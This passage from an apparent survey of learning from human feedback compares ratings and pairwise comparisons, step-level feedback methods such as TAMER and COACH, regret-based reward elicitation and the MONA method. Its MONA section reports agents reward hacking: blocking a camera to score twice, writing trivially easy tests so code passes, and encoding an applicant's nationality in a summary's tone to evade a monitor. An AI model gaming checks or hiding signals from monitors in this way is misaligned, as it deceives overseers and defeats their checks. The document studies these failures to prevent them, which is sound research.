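With two classes, a rating, like a comparison, carries at most one bit, so ratings could provide more information per minute in this study only because people gave more of them. The runner did not fit the pattern in the table. Many of its pairs looked almost the same, and comparing two clips took more than twice as long as rating one, so comparisons were slower per clip too. Practice may also affect speed. The raters in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds to compare two clips as long as the ones in this study, about the time these participants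 needed to rate one.

In questionnaires, participants said comparisons were more demanding and more discouraging, and thought they had done better with ratings. They liked the two formats equally, although one participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

The evidence on how well the agents learned is weaker. For the runner and the swimmer, White and colleagues report that average performance with ratings was similar to or better than with comparisons, but they give no significance tests, and one of the seven runners trained on ratings failed badly. Ratings looked clearly better when the researchers plotted results from only the three most successful participants, whom they picked after seeing the results. One of the researchers also got better results with ratings, but did only one run per format and task. For the backflip, the researchers watched videos of the best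 agents and thought the one trained on ratings came closer to what they wanted, but everyone who judged the videos knew which format had produced them.

The study may also have used too few classes. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips of the runner with 2 to 8 classes, and the agent learned better with 3 to 7 than with 2 or 8. With simulated raters, the best number depended on the robot. A walking robot did better with ratings than with comparisons when there were five or six classes. A four-legged robot did so with two or three, and its results got worse with more.

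Kharyal and colleagues let people choose the number of classes. Eight people each rated 100 clips of one or both of two simulated robots, using between 4 and 12 classes, and sometimes put only one clip in a class. They reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they made no comparisons, so the study can't show which format is easier. R4 learned better from these ratings than White and colleagues' method did (p < 0.006). The researchers used only simulated raters to test R4 against methods that learn from comparisons. R4 did at least as well on all six tasks, although its simulated rater viewed half as many clips. But simulated raters don't get tired or change their standards. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review covering 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-based methods on people other than themselves.

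### Where comparisons do better

Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that people find comparisons easier than ratings in some domains. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, had already found this in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. The workers judged things such as the area of a circle, a person's age in a photograph or how well an image matched a search. Some entered a number for each item, while others answered the same questions by comparing two items at a time. Comparisons took less time and produced fewer errors in every experiment. When judging distances between cities, workers who entered numbers put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, hardly better than guessing, while those who compared distances directly got 17% wrong.

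For 16 distances, people took a median of 305 seconds to give numbers and 84 seconds to make comparisons. Part of the difference is that each comparison covers two distances. But if each distance appeared in one pair, people still took only about 10 seconds per comparison, against 19 seconds per number. White and colleagues found that ratings were faster than comparisons, probably because calling a clip good or bad is much easier than giving an exact number.

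A number can carry more information than a choice, so the format with fewer errors per answer may not give the better result. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers. A team training an agent could do this with runs whose outcomes it has already checked.

Experts also use scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting, in three groups of five, rate 50 paintings per group from 1 to 5 and then compare them in pairs. Although all of them had seen reference paintings for the score levels, some gave the extreme scores 1 and 5 only 10% of the time, and others up to 81%. All five experts in a group agreed on 28.7% of pairs when the researchers inferred choices from the ratings, and on 42.4% when the experts compared the pairs directly. This increase in agreement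 tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as a painting's artistic conception. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data* (2020) similarly found, in data from online workers, that direct choices differed more clearly from choices inferred from scores when the task was more subjective.

The experts spent about 7 hours on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons, mainly because each compared 612 pairs, half of those possible. They also rated the paintings first, so they already knew them when they made the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the formats work best together, with comparisons determining the order and the ratings that experts agree on determining the level.

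The format that people find easier can teach an agent less well. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of behaviours and 21 minutes using a tool to compare whole groups. They found pairs easier, but group comparisons led to better agents in seven of ten sessions, with an average reward of 1,043 against 648 for pairs.

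### Would the same person give the same answer in both formats?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of chatbot answers. The order implied by the ratings matched the direct comparison for just 40.6% of pairs, and about 33% would have matched by chance, given the proportions of ties and winners. In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Only 14.2% of all pairs had opposite winners.

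Some of the inconsistency between the ratings and the comparisons would have appeared even if everyone had used the same format, because different people gave them, 13 in each group. Within the comparison group, a fourth person agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. The same person may also choose differently the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them.

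In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the same people gave both kinds of feedback. They saw two chatbot answers together, rated each from 1 to 5 and then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90), partly because people gave both in one sitting and the researchers removed outlying preferences. Comparisons still added detail, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had a consistent winner.

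Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of feedback and tested how often they picked the better of two answers, using nearly 3,000 pairs. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and the one trained on people's preferences between answers scored 91.5%. Giving more weight to strong preferences raised the second score to 92.7%, and training the ratings model further on weighted preferences produced a score of 93.7%. The two kinds of feedback worked about equally well in this experiment.

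The result can also depend on the format of the test, since a test that uses only one format may favour the model trained on that format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 chatbot answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference chatbot, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the improvement was 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model.

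Neither ratings nor comparisons show well how much worse one outcome is than another. A person will nearly always prefer a slow delivery to a fall down the stairwell, and put the fall in the lowest rating class, whether the fall should take off 20 points or 60. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, for over 25,000 pairs. The participants estimated that this took only 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. But they didn't actually pay, and putting a price on a fall still requires a person to imagine what it would be like.

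### What a rating does to the forecast

People in these experiments had little to forecast. A runner's speed is visible within two seconds, and a painting has no later consequences. But if a clip ends with the delivery robot two steps from the stairwell, a person rating it faces the same problem as a person comparing it with another clip. She can call it good because nothing has gone wrong yet, or bad because she expects a fall. White and colleagues' method and R4 both attribute her answer to rewards within the clip, so any forecast she makes would end up in the learned reward. A person rating a single action would have even more to forecast.

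When clips stop before the outcome, a designer can pair two with the same end state so that the person's forecast cancels out of the comparison. A rating of a single clip would still depend on that forecast. When clips include the outcome, comparisons lose this advantage, and ratings require less viewing. For example, a team training a robot to stack boxes would need its raters to watch 300 complete runs to collect 300 ratings, but 600 to collect 300 comparisons between new runs. A rating of whether the stack stayed up would also depend much less on the rater's standards than a rating of how well the robot moved.

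## Can people judge one step at a time?

The shortest piece of behaviour a person can judge is a single action. Someone watching the delivery robot presses one button when it does something good and another when it does something bad. This takes hardly any viewing time and makes it clear which step she was judging, but the learner still has to infer what she meant by "good".

Suppose the robot stands at a junction where three corridors lead to the door. The short one takes 4 steps, the middle one 6 and the long one 8, so they are worth 6, 4 and 2 points. When the person reacts to the first step into a corridor, she may be reporting its reward, whether it is the correct step, or its advantage over what the robot usually does at the junction:

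| First step into | Reward | Correct? | Advantage if the robot usually takes the long corridor | Advantage if it usually takes the short one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | −1 | Yes | +4 | 0 |
| Middle corridor | −1 | No | +2 | −2 |
| Long corridor | −1 | No | 0 | −4 |

If she reports advantage, she praises the step into the middle corridor while the robot is still bad at the task and criticises the same step once the robot has improved. Unless she reports only reward, she has to know where the corridors lead, just as she does when comparing two actions.

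### Collecting praise by going in circles

Some early systems treated the feedback as reward and trained the agent to collect as much of it as possible. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues in which pressing a button gave a reward of +0.5 or −0.5 and not pressing gave 0. The agent learned useful behaviour when trainers were consistent, but its behaviour was worse when they weren't.

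Even a consistent trainer can teach such an agent the wrong thing. Suppose she gives the robot 1 point for every step that brings it closer to the door and ignores the other steps. From 6 steps away, the robot can earn 6 points by making the delivery. It can also drive round a pillar in laps of 8 steps, 4 of which bring it closer to the door. After two laps it has 8 points, and it can go on for ever. The trainer only meant that each rewarded step was progress. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier studies often found such "positive reward cycles" when agents treated human feedback as reward.

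If the trainer also took away a point for every step in the wrong direction, a lap would earn nothing. But people don't reliably do this. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Loftin and colleagues in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mostly punished. Silence is also ambiguous, and Cederborg and colleagues could change what it meant by giving trainers different instructions.

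Brad Knox and Peter Stone avoided the cycles in 2008 with a method called TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement". A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback *H* for each action in each state, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$\hat H = \arg\min_{\hat H}\sum_t\big(\hat H(s_t,a_t)-H(s_t,a_t)\big)^2, \qquad a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

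The agent never adds up feedback over time, so it can't gain by repeating a step. At every point beside the pillar, it predicts praise for moving closer and none for moving away, so it moves closer until it arrives. The trainer has to consider where each step leads, because the agent doesn't look ahead.

TAMER is hard to classify because it learns the feedback as if it were a reward but uses it as if it were a long-run value. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) puts it under reward, while a 2021 survey by the same group puts it under value. Both surveys also report that Warnell and colleagues (2018) used a version of TAMER with neural networks to train agents on an Atari bowling game. The agents ended up playing better than the people who had trained them, so a trainer doesn't have to be good at a task to judge it usefully.

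A third approach, called Advise, takes feedback as a statement about correctness and allows for mistakes. If a trainer is right with probability *C*, and has called an action right Δ more times than wrong, the probability that the action is good is

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If a trainer is right 80% of the time and calls an action "right" three more times than she calls it "wrong", the probability that the action is right is 0.98. The formula assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she believes that a locked door is open, she'll make the same mistake every time, and repeating the question will only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

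### The same step, praised or punished

TAMER and Advise both assume that a trainer reacts to an action the same way whatever the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. The researchers told participants that the dog had had some training and was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

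Each participant watched three rounds and reacted to every step with a slider, which ran from a mild electric shock (−50) to praise and treats (+50). The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, but in the third round it was always alright. The researchers compared the reactions to the first step of that round, which was identical for everyone:

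| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Behaviour in the third round | Mean feedback on its first step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to reward the step, while the other two groups tended to punish it. The first group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), but those two didn't differ significantly from each other.

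This result is good evidence that feedback depends on what the learner did before, but it only partly fits the advantage interpretation. If people had reported exact advantages, the group whose dog was alright throughout should have given feedback of about 0, since the dog did what it always did. Instead they punished it, as people would if they were judging correctness. The researchers also told participants how good the dog was before they started, which may have encouraged them to judge it against that standard. In the whole-clip ratings discussed above, this kind of shift would count as a change in the rater's standards, but MacGlashan and colleagues treat it as information about how the learner is improving.

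Their method, COACH ("convergent actor-critic by humans"), uses each piece of feedback *f* to change the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy π, and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely in that state, and punishment makes it less likely. If *f* is the advantage, these changes raise the expected return on average, and the agent doesn't have to estimate long-run values itself.

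Advantage feedback also suits the way people like to train. At the junction, a trainer can praise the robot for taking the middle corridor while its habit is to take the long one, then withhold praise until it takes the short one. Once the robot always takes the short corridor, the advantage of doing so is 0, so she can stop giving feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues note that TAMER can unlearn a behaviour when praise tapers off like this. They used COACH to train a physical robot to perform five behaviours. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds and people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so COACH applies feedback to slightly earlier actions.

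### One learner for three kinds of feedback

A designer rarely knows in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proved that E-COACH, a variant of COACH, can learn from reward, correctness or advantage without being told which one it is receiving. The proof shows that it settles on a policy that small changes normally can't improve, though a better one may exist.

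E-COACH credits each piece of feedback to all the actions taken so far in the attempt and gives later feedback less weight. If the trainer reports rewards, each action is credited with the return that follows from it. If she reports advantages, those of later actions average 0 under the current policy, so only the action's own advantage remains. If she gives 1 for every correct action and 0 for every wrong one, the agent gets the highest total by always acting correctly.

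The argument about correctness relies on adding up an endless series of 1s, so the praise must continue after the task is finished. If it stopped when the parcel arrived, the circling problem would return. With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot 5 steps from the door would collect 4.5 by driving straight there and 10.3 by stepping back and forth for ever.

Shah and colleagues also show that the original COACH can learn the wrong action because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, one direction gives 10 points immediately, and the other gives 4 immediately and 10 one step later. An agent with a discount factor below 0.6 should take the first, but COACH learns to take the second. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH learned from all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with reward feedback, as it would at the junction, where the agent loses 1 point at every step.

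The proofs assume that a trainer sticks to one kind of feedback and applies it consistently. The people who trained the virtual dog seem to have mixed two kinds. An algorithm that works for each kind alone may still learn the wrong behaviour from a mixture, and the simulations didn't test this.

### Letting people choose the moments

People can choose which steps to judge, as they did in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). In a simulated house, an agent followed a human player's spoken-style instructions, such as to take a tissue roll to the bathtub. Raters watched five-minute recordings and clicked wherever they noticed clear progress or a clear mistake, such as picking up the roll or dropping it, respectively. They made an average of 14 marks per recording and 5.1 million in total.

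The researchers had decided against comparing pairs of recordings because two free conversations about different tasks have too little in common. They instead treated each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same recording. If a rater marked progress between them, the later moment was better, and if she marked a mistake, the earlier one was. They fitted a function *U* to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and rewarded the agent for each change in it:

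$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is everything the agent has seen and heard up to time *t*. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the final *U* minus the initial *U*. A robot that drives round a pillar and returns to an equally good situation would therefore gain nothing. However, *U* depends on the entire history and not only on the current position. If raters marked the progress in each lap but not the steps back, *U* could rise with every lap.

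The agent had first learned by imitating people. Further training on the marks raised its success rate in live sessions to 89%, or 93% of the rate people achieved in the same role. In a separate test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as an agent trained only by imitation. The method worked for tasks like these, where a person can usually see at once whether a step helped.

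Abramson and colleagues warn that when people can't tell whether a step helps in the long run, they may mark what is easy to judge locally, which would produce short-sighted agents. Suppose a delivery robot has to drive away from a locked door to fetch the key. If raters mark this as a mistake, the robot may learn not to fetch keys. The method also gives every mark the same weight, so a small wrong turn counts as much as dropping the parcel.

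### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

TAMER made the agent short-sighted so that it could learn from human feedback. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence. These are hard to catch because each step can look harmless.

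MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent takes an action and receives the immediate reward $r^I$. An overseer, who can be a person or a program, also estimates how much the action improves the agent's prospects and gives it an approval score $r^A$. Training then looks for the policy that does best on the current step alone:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\big]$$

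Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, an action gets no credit for later rewards, so any planning has to come from the overseer's approval, which she must give without seeing what the action led to.

One of the test environments is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. It gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. A 10-step intended solution would earn 0.90 points and a 25-step hack would earn 1.75, so ordinary training favours the hack. Under MONA, blocking the camera loses the agent 0.01 points and earns no approval, because the overseer sees no use in it. The agent therefore doesn't learn to do it, even though the overseer never had to recognise it as cheating.

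In the version with a neural network, an agent given ordinary training hacked the camera in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. An agent trained with MONA never hacked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. The approval came from the exact values of a policy that already behaved well, which no real overseer could supply. In a simpler version without a neural network, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. When the errors were large, the agent needed to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the hack.

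The other two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. The score for the tests measured whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests, so its programs did well on those and badly on a hidden set. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the hidden tests.

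In the second, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it in only 70% of cases. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Its decisions became much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality and were about as good as they could be without it.

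Both methods received the same feedback, so the difference came from the horizon. In the loan task, the content of the feedback hardly mattered. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, ordinary training still produced much the same hidden code. The task shows what a short horizon prevents, but not how good an overseer's forecasts need to be. In all three environments, approval came from a language model or a calculation, not a person. The researchers also tried an auction game in which they expected two bidders to learn to collude under ordinary training, but the bidders never settled on colluding, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

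### What can a wrong forecast teach the agent?

MONA limits what a wrong forecast can teach the agent, but it still relies on a human forecast. If the overseer thinks the storeroom is a safe shortcut, when the robot always breaks something there, she'll approve of the steps that lead to it and the robot will learn to go there. In this case, her mistake does as much damage as it would with any other method.

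Suppose she also rates every step too highly when the corridor lights are off, because she can't see the robot scraping the walls. An agent trained on the sum of all later ratings would gain by first driving to the switch and turning the lights off. Under MONA, it gains nothing from those later ratings, so the trip to the switch would need her approval at the time, and she has no reason to give it. The agent can still learn plans that she wrongly thinks are good, but it has no incentive to set up situations in which she'll make mistakes later.

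Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. A MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the current reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still benefit from making a bad step look good right away. A chatbot can flatter the user within a single answer, and the programming model could write code that just lists the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and using other methods to improve her judgement of single steps.

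The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each summary and used the copy's result as the approval. The hidden code came back, because the copy responded to the tone of the summary and made more profitable decisions. The researchers therefore prefer to have the overseer predict how useful an action will be without seeing its results. An even more cautious overseer would approve only actions that would help her finish the task herself, but this would rule out many good plans that she could understand and not carry out.

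Step-level supervision of reasoning has a different purpose. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) studied this approach, which gives feedback on each step of a solution and not only on the final answer. A person can often check whether a line of algebra follows from the one before without forecasting whether it will help solve the problem. But if training adds up the scores, the agent still looks for steps that please the overseer now and lead to higher scores later. Farquhar and colleagues' ordinary agents still hacked their rewards when they received step-level feedback.

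Later work often replaces human step labels with labels calculated from how solutions turn out. These are cheaper, but MONA excludes this kind of feedback. Researchers were still scoring single steps in 2026, now for agents doing household and office tasks. If the judging model sees what follows a step, as in the earlier microwave example, its score is more informative about the long run, but the agent can also earn approval through consequences that the model evaluates wrongly.

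### What MONA gives up

An agent trained this way won't learn a strategy whose early steps make no sense to the overseer, however well it works. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance.

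They reply that in Go the rules define what winning means, so a surprising strategy with a high score must be good. For most real tasks, the score is only a rough measure of what people want. A strategy nobody understands may score highly because it is brilliant or because it exploits an error in the measure, and the overseer can't tell which. They also point out that MONA doesn't limit the agent to human performance. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, and with perfect approval it finds the best policy.

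In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems much more capable than those of the time, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, because those could do only limited harm and developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking. They compared training an agent against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the training can leave only the misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't detect.

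A short horizon doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. An agent can take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good, or because it learned to plan ahead in earlier training. Richard Ngo raised a similar objection to short-sighted training in 2020, arguing that a model might learn to optimise internally regardless of the horizon used in training. A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean a lower return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

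In an independent follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval. The best agent never hacked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent this weak at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe. Heath also checked the original figures for the neural network, but used the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so a full new training run is still needed to confirm them.

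### How retraining can bring back the long run

Developers can also lose the benefit of a short horizon by retraining. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that training a system step by step on predicted long-term metrics can amount to long-horizon optimisation if developers keep repeating it. For example, a recommender system might choose each video by how likely the user is to still be subscribed next month. The system optimises only one choice at a time, but its predictions are based on what happened after earlier versions made their choices.

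The camera task shows how this could work. Suppose the first agent sometimes pushes a box in front of the camera by accident and then scores twice. A program trained on records of its behaviour to predict long-term scores will predict a high score when the camera is blocked. The second agent, which takes the step with the highest predicted score, will block the camera whenever it is one push away from doing so. In its records, the positions before that push will also lead to high scores, so the third agent will seek them out. After enough rounds, the agents will carry out the whole hack, although none was trained to look more than one step ahead.

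This is a form of policy iteration, a standard way to find the best long-run policy by repeatedly making one-step improvements. It works because every round uses measured results, which MONA doesn't allow the approval to use. But a human overseer also learns from experience. If she sees that agents that nudge a certain box tend to score well, she may start to approve of the nudge before she understands why it works.

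## Can a planner work out the long run from answers about its parts?

In MONA, the overseer does the forecasting. In the opposite arrangement, people say only how good or bad particular results are, and a program works out which results each policy leads to. For the two routes to the door, a person would say how bad a fall down the stairs is. A planner would then use a map of the building and a record of how often the robot falls to work out how likely a fall is on each route.

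Suppose the robot falls on 1 in 20 trips along the short route, and a fall makes the return of the trip −*L*. The short route is then worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05*L* = 7.6 − 0.05*L*, and the safe route is worth 4. The short route is better only if *L* is below 72, so the planner can choose correctly without knowing the exact value of *L*, as long as it knows whether *L* is above or below 72.

### Asking only what could change the plan

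Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, build a method on this idea. Their planner starts with a lower and an upper bound for the reward of every action in every state, and it knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state. For every policy, it considers the rewards within the bounds that would make the policy look worst compared with the best alternative. It then picks the policy for which this worst loss is smallest:

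$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\max_{g}\;\big(r \cdot g - r \cdot f\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ contains all the rewards that fit the bounds, and *f* and *g* are policies, written as lists of how often each one takes each action in each state. The return of policy *f* under reward *r* is *r* · *f*, the sum of these frequencies multiplied by their rewards. The formula gives the *minimax regret*, which measures the loss of a whole policy, whereas the regret in the earlier preference models measured the loss in one segment.

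Suppose the planner only knows that *L* is between 20 and 120. It can ask whether *L* is below 70, halfway between the bounds. The table shows the worst loss for each route before and after the answer:

| What the planner knows about *L* | Worst loss on the short route | Worst loss on the safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Between 20 and 120 | 2.4 (if *L* is 120) | 2.6 (if *L* is 20) |
| Between 20 and 70 | 0 | 2.6 (if *L* is 20) |
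| Between 70 and 120 | 2.4 (if *L* is 120) | 0.1 (if *L* is 70) |

One question is enough, whichever answer the person gives. If she says *L* is below 70, the short route is best for every remaining value, although the planner still only knows *L* to within 50 points. If she says *L* is above 70, the safe route can lose at most 0.1, which hardly justifies another question. Before the question, the planner could limit its worst loss to 1.25 by choosing randomly, with a 52% chance of taking the short route. A more common rule in earlier work, which chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return, would start with the safe route, even though that could give up 2.6 points per trip.

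People find it hard to say whether a fall is worse than a loss of 70 points, but Regan and Boutilier point out that a planner can replace this question with a choice between a sure result and a gamble. A delivery in 45 steps has a return of −35, and one in 10 steps has a return of 0. The planner can ask whether the person would prefer a delivery that certainly takes 45 steps or a coin toss between a 10-step delivery and a fall. If she prefers the coin toss, *L* is below 70.

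When many rewards are unknown, the planner also has to choose which one to ask about. For each reward, it multiplies the gap between the bounds by how often the robot would collect that reward, either under the current plan or under the rival policy that makes the plan look worst. It asks about the reward with the highest product. If neither policy enters the storeroom, the planner doesn't ask how bad it is to knock something over there.

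Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, giving 50 unknown rewards per task. The minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it. At the end, the gaps between the upper and lower bounds on the rewards still added up to 67.8% of their original width. A simpler rule that always asked about the widest gap reduced this figure to 15.6%, but it took longer to find a good policy.

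In a larger test, the planner divided three units of computing capacity between two servers as demand changed. Regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

These numbers are far smaller than the 15,000 choices that Marklund and Van Roy's learner needed for 25 rewards and 25 values, but that learner had to handle random errors in the answers and estimate every reward accurately. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, a program that used the true reward answered every question correctly. But people found questions about gambles hard to understand in Hui and Boutilier's toolbar study, and the order of their valuations changed with the form of the question in Shubatt and Yang's study. One wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward. If *L* is really 30 and the person mistakenly chooses the sure result, the planner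 takes the safe route and calculates that it can lose at most 0.1 points per trip, when it actually loses 2.1. Regan and Boutilier leave the handling of such errors to future work.

The method also fails if people include the future in their answers. Suppose the robot needs a key for the door, and a person says that standing at the key cupboard is worth 5 points because the key makes the delivery possible. The planner adds these 5 points to the value of the delivery, so it counts part of the delivery twice. It may even send the robot back to the cupboard repeatedly. Regan and Boutilier say that rewards are hard to specify partly because people confuse reward with long-term value in this way, but their method doesn't address the problem. They suggest showing people summaries of a policy's expected results, such as the number of deliveries and falls, so that nobody has to guess what a state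 will lead to.

Exact calculation also becomes slow as the number of states grows. An approximate version was much faster, with an average error well under 10%.

### When the planner has the wrong model

Suppose the robot actually falls on 1 in 5 trips beside the stairwell. The short route is then worth 6.4 − 0.2*L*, which is at most 2.4 if *L* is at least 20. The safe route is better for every possible answer, so a planner with the right figure wouldn't need to ask anything. The planner that uses 1 in 20 asks its question, learns that *L* is below 70, and sends the robot past the stairs. It calculates a worst loss of 0, but actually loses between 1.6 and 11.6 points per trip. Asking more about how bad a fall is wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the person's answers are correct.

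An error like this is still easier to find than a wrong forecast inside somebody's preference. The designer can count how often the robot falls, correct the figure and keep all the answers about rewards. She can also give the planner a range for the chance of a fall and have it choose the policy with the best worst case. Regan and Boutilier note that most earlier research on planning with uncertain models focused on this kind of uncertainty.

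A range only helps with uncertainties that the designer has thought of. If the model contains no people at the bottom of the stairs, the planner will never ask how bad it would be for the robot to land on one. A person who watches the robot or judges a whole run might think of that danger, but she can't raise it when she only answers questions about listed results.

### Comparing sampled continuations

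A planner can also simulate the results of actions, so that the judge compares those results instead of imagining them. Experts often have to predict results themselves. Chess annotators, for example, have to foresee the rest of the game when they mark moves with symbols from "blunder" to "excellent move". Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues use such annotations to motivate *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but the method they test replaces the expert's forecast with simulation.

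The method begins with a random policy and a sample of states. In each state, the simulator tries every action several times, following the current policy after each one. If the runs that begin with one action are clearly better than those that begin with another, the method records a preference for the first action in that state. It then trains a new policy to rank actions by these preferences and repeats the process with that policy.

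The judge doesn't have to know the best way to continue, because the simulator shows how the current policy would continue. At the junction beside the stairwell, she would see the robot's falls and deliveries under that policy. But her answer holds only for that policy, so once the robot has learned to steer, the simulator has to produce new runs for another comparison.

The researchers tried the method on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. They compared it with an older method that learns from a state only if one action clearly beats all the others. With nine possible actions, one action clearly beat the rest in 27% of the sampled states in the pole problem, while at least one pair of actions differed clearly in 78%. In the car problem, the figures were 15% and 54%. As the number of actions increased, the new method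 therefore learned successful policies more often than the older one.

Numerical rewards decided every comparison in these two problems, so the results show that pairwise answers use simulated runs efficiently, but not that people could supply those answers. With 100 sampled states, 5 actions and 20 runs per action, which is within the range the researchers tested, one round takes 10,000 runs and produces up to 1,000 preferences. A person would need to see summaries of the runs or judge only a few of them.

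Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe a case where numbers are hard to justify. In an earlier simulation of cancer treatment, other researchers had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead count a treatment as better if the patient survives it and doesn't survive the other. If the patient survives both, they compare tumour size and side effects separately. If one treatment is better on tumour size but worse on side effects, the method records no preference, so nobody has to say how much tumour growth a given side effect is worth.

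### Correcting a reward only where it fails

Often a designer can write down most of what matters and overlooks something. The delivery robot's reward of −1 per step and 10 for the delivery is sensible until the robot finds a shortcut through a meeting room. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps such a hand-written reward and learns only a correction *g*:

$$r_{\text{repaired}} = r_{\text{hand-written}} + g$$

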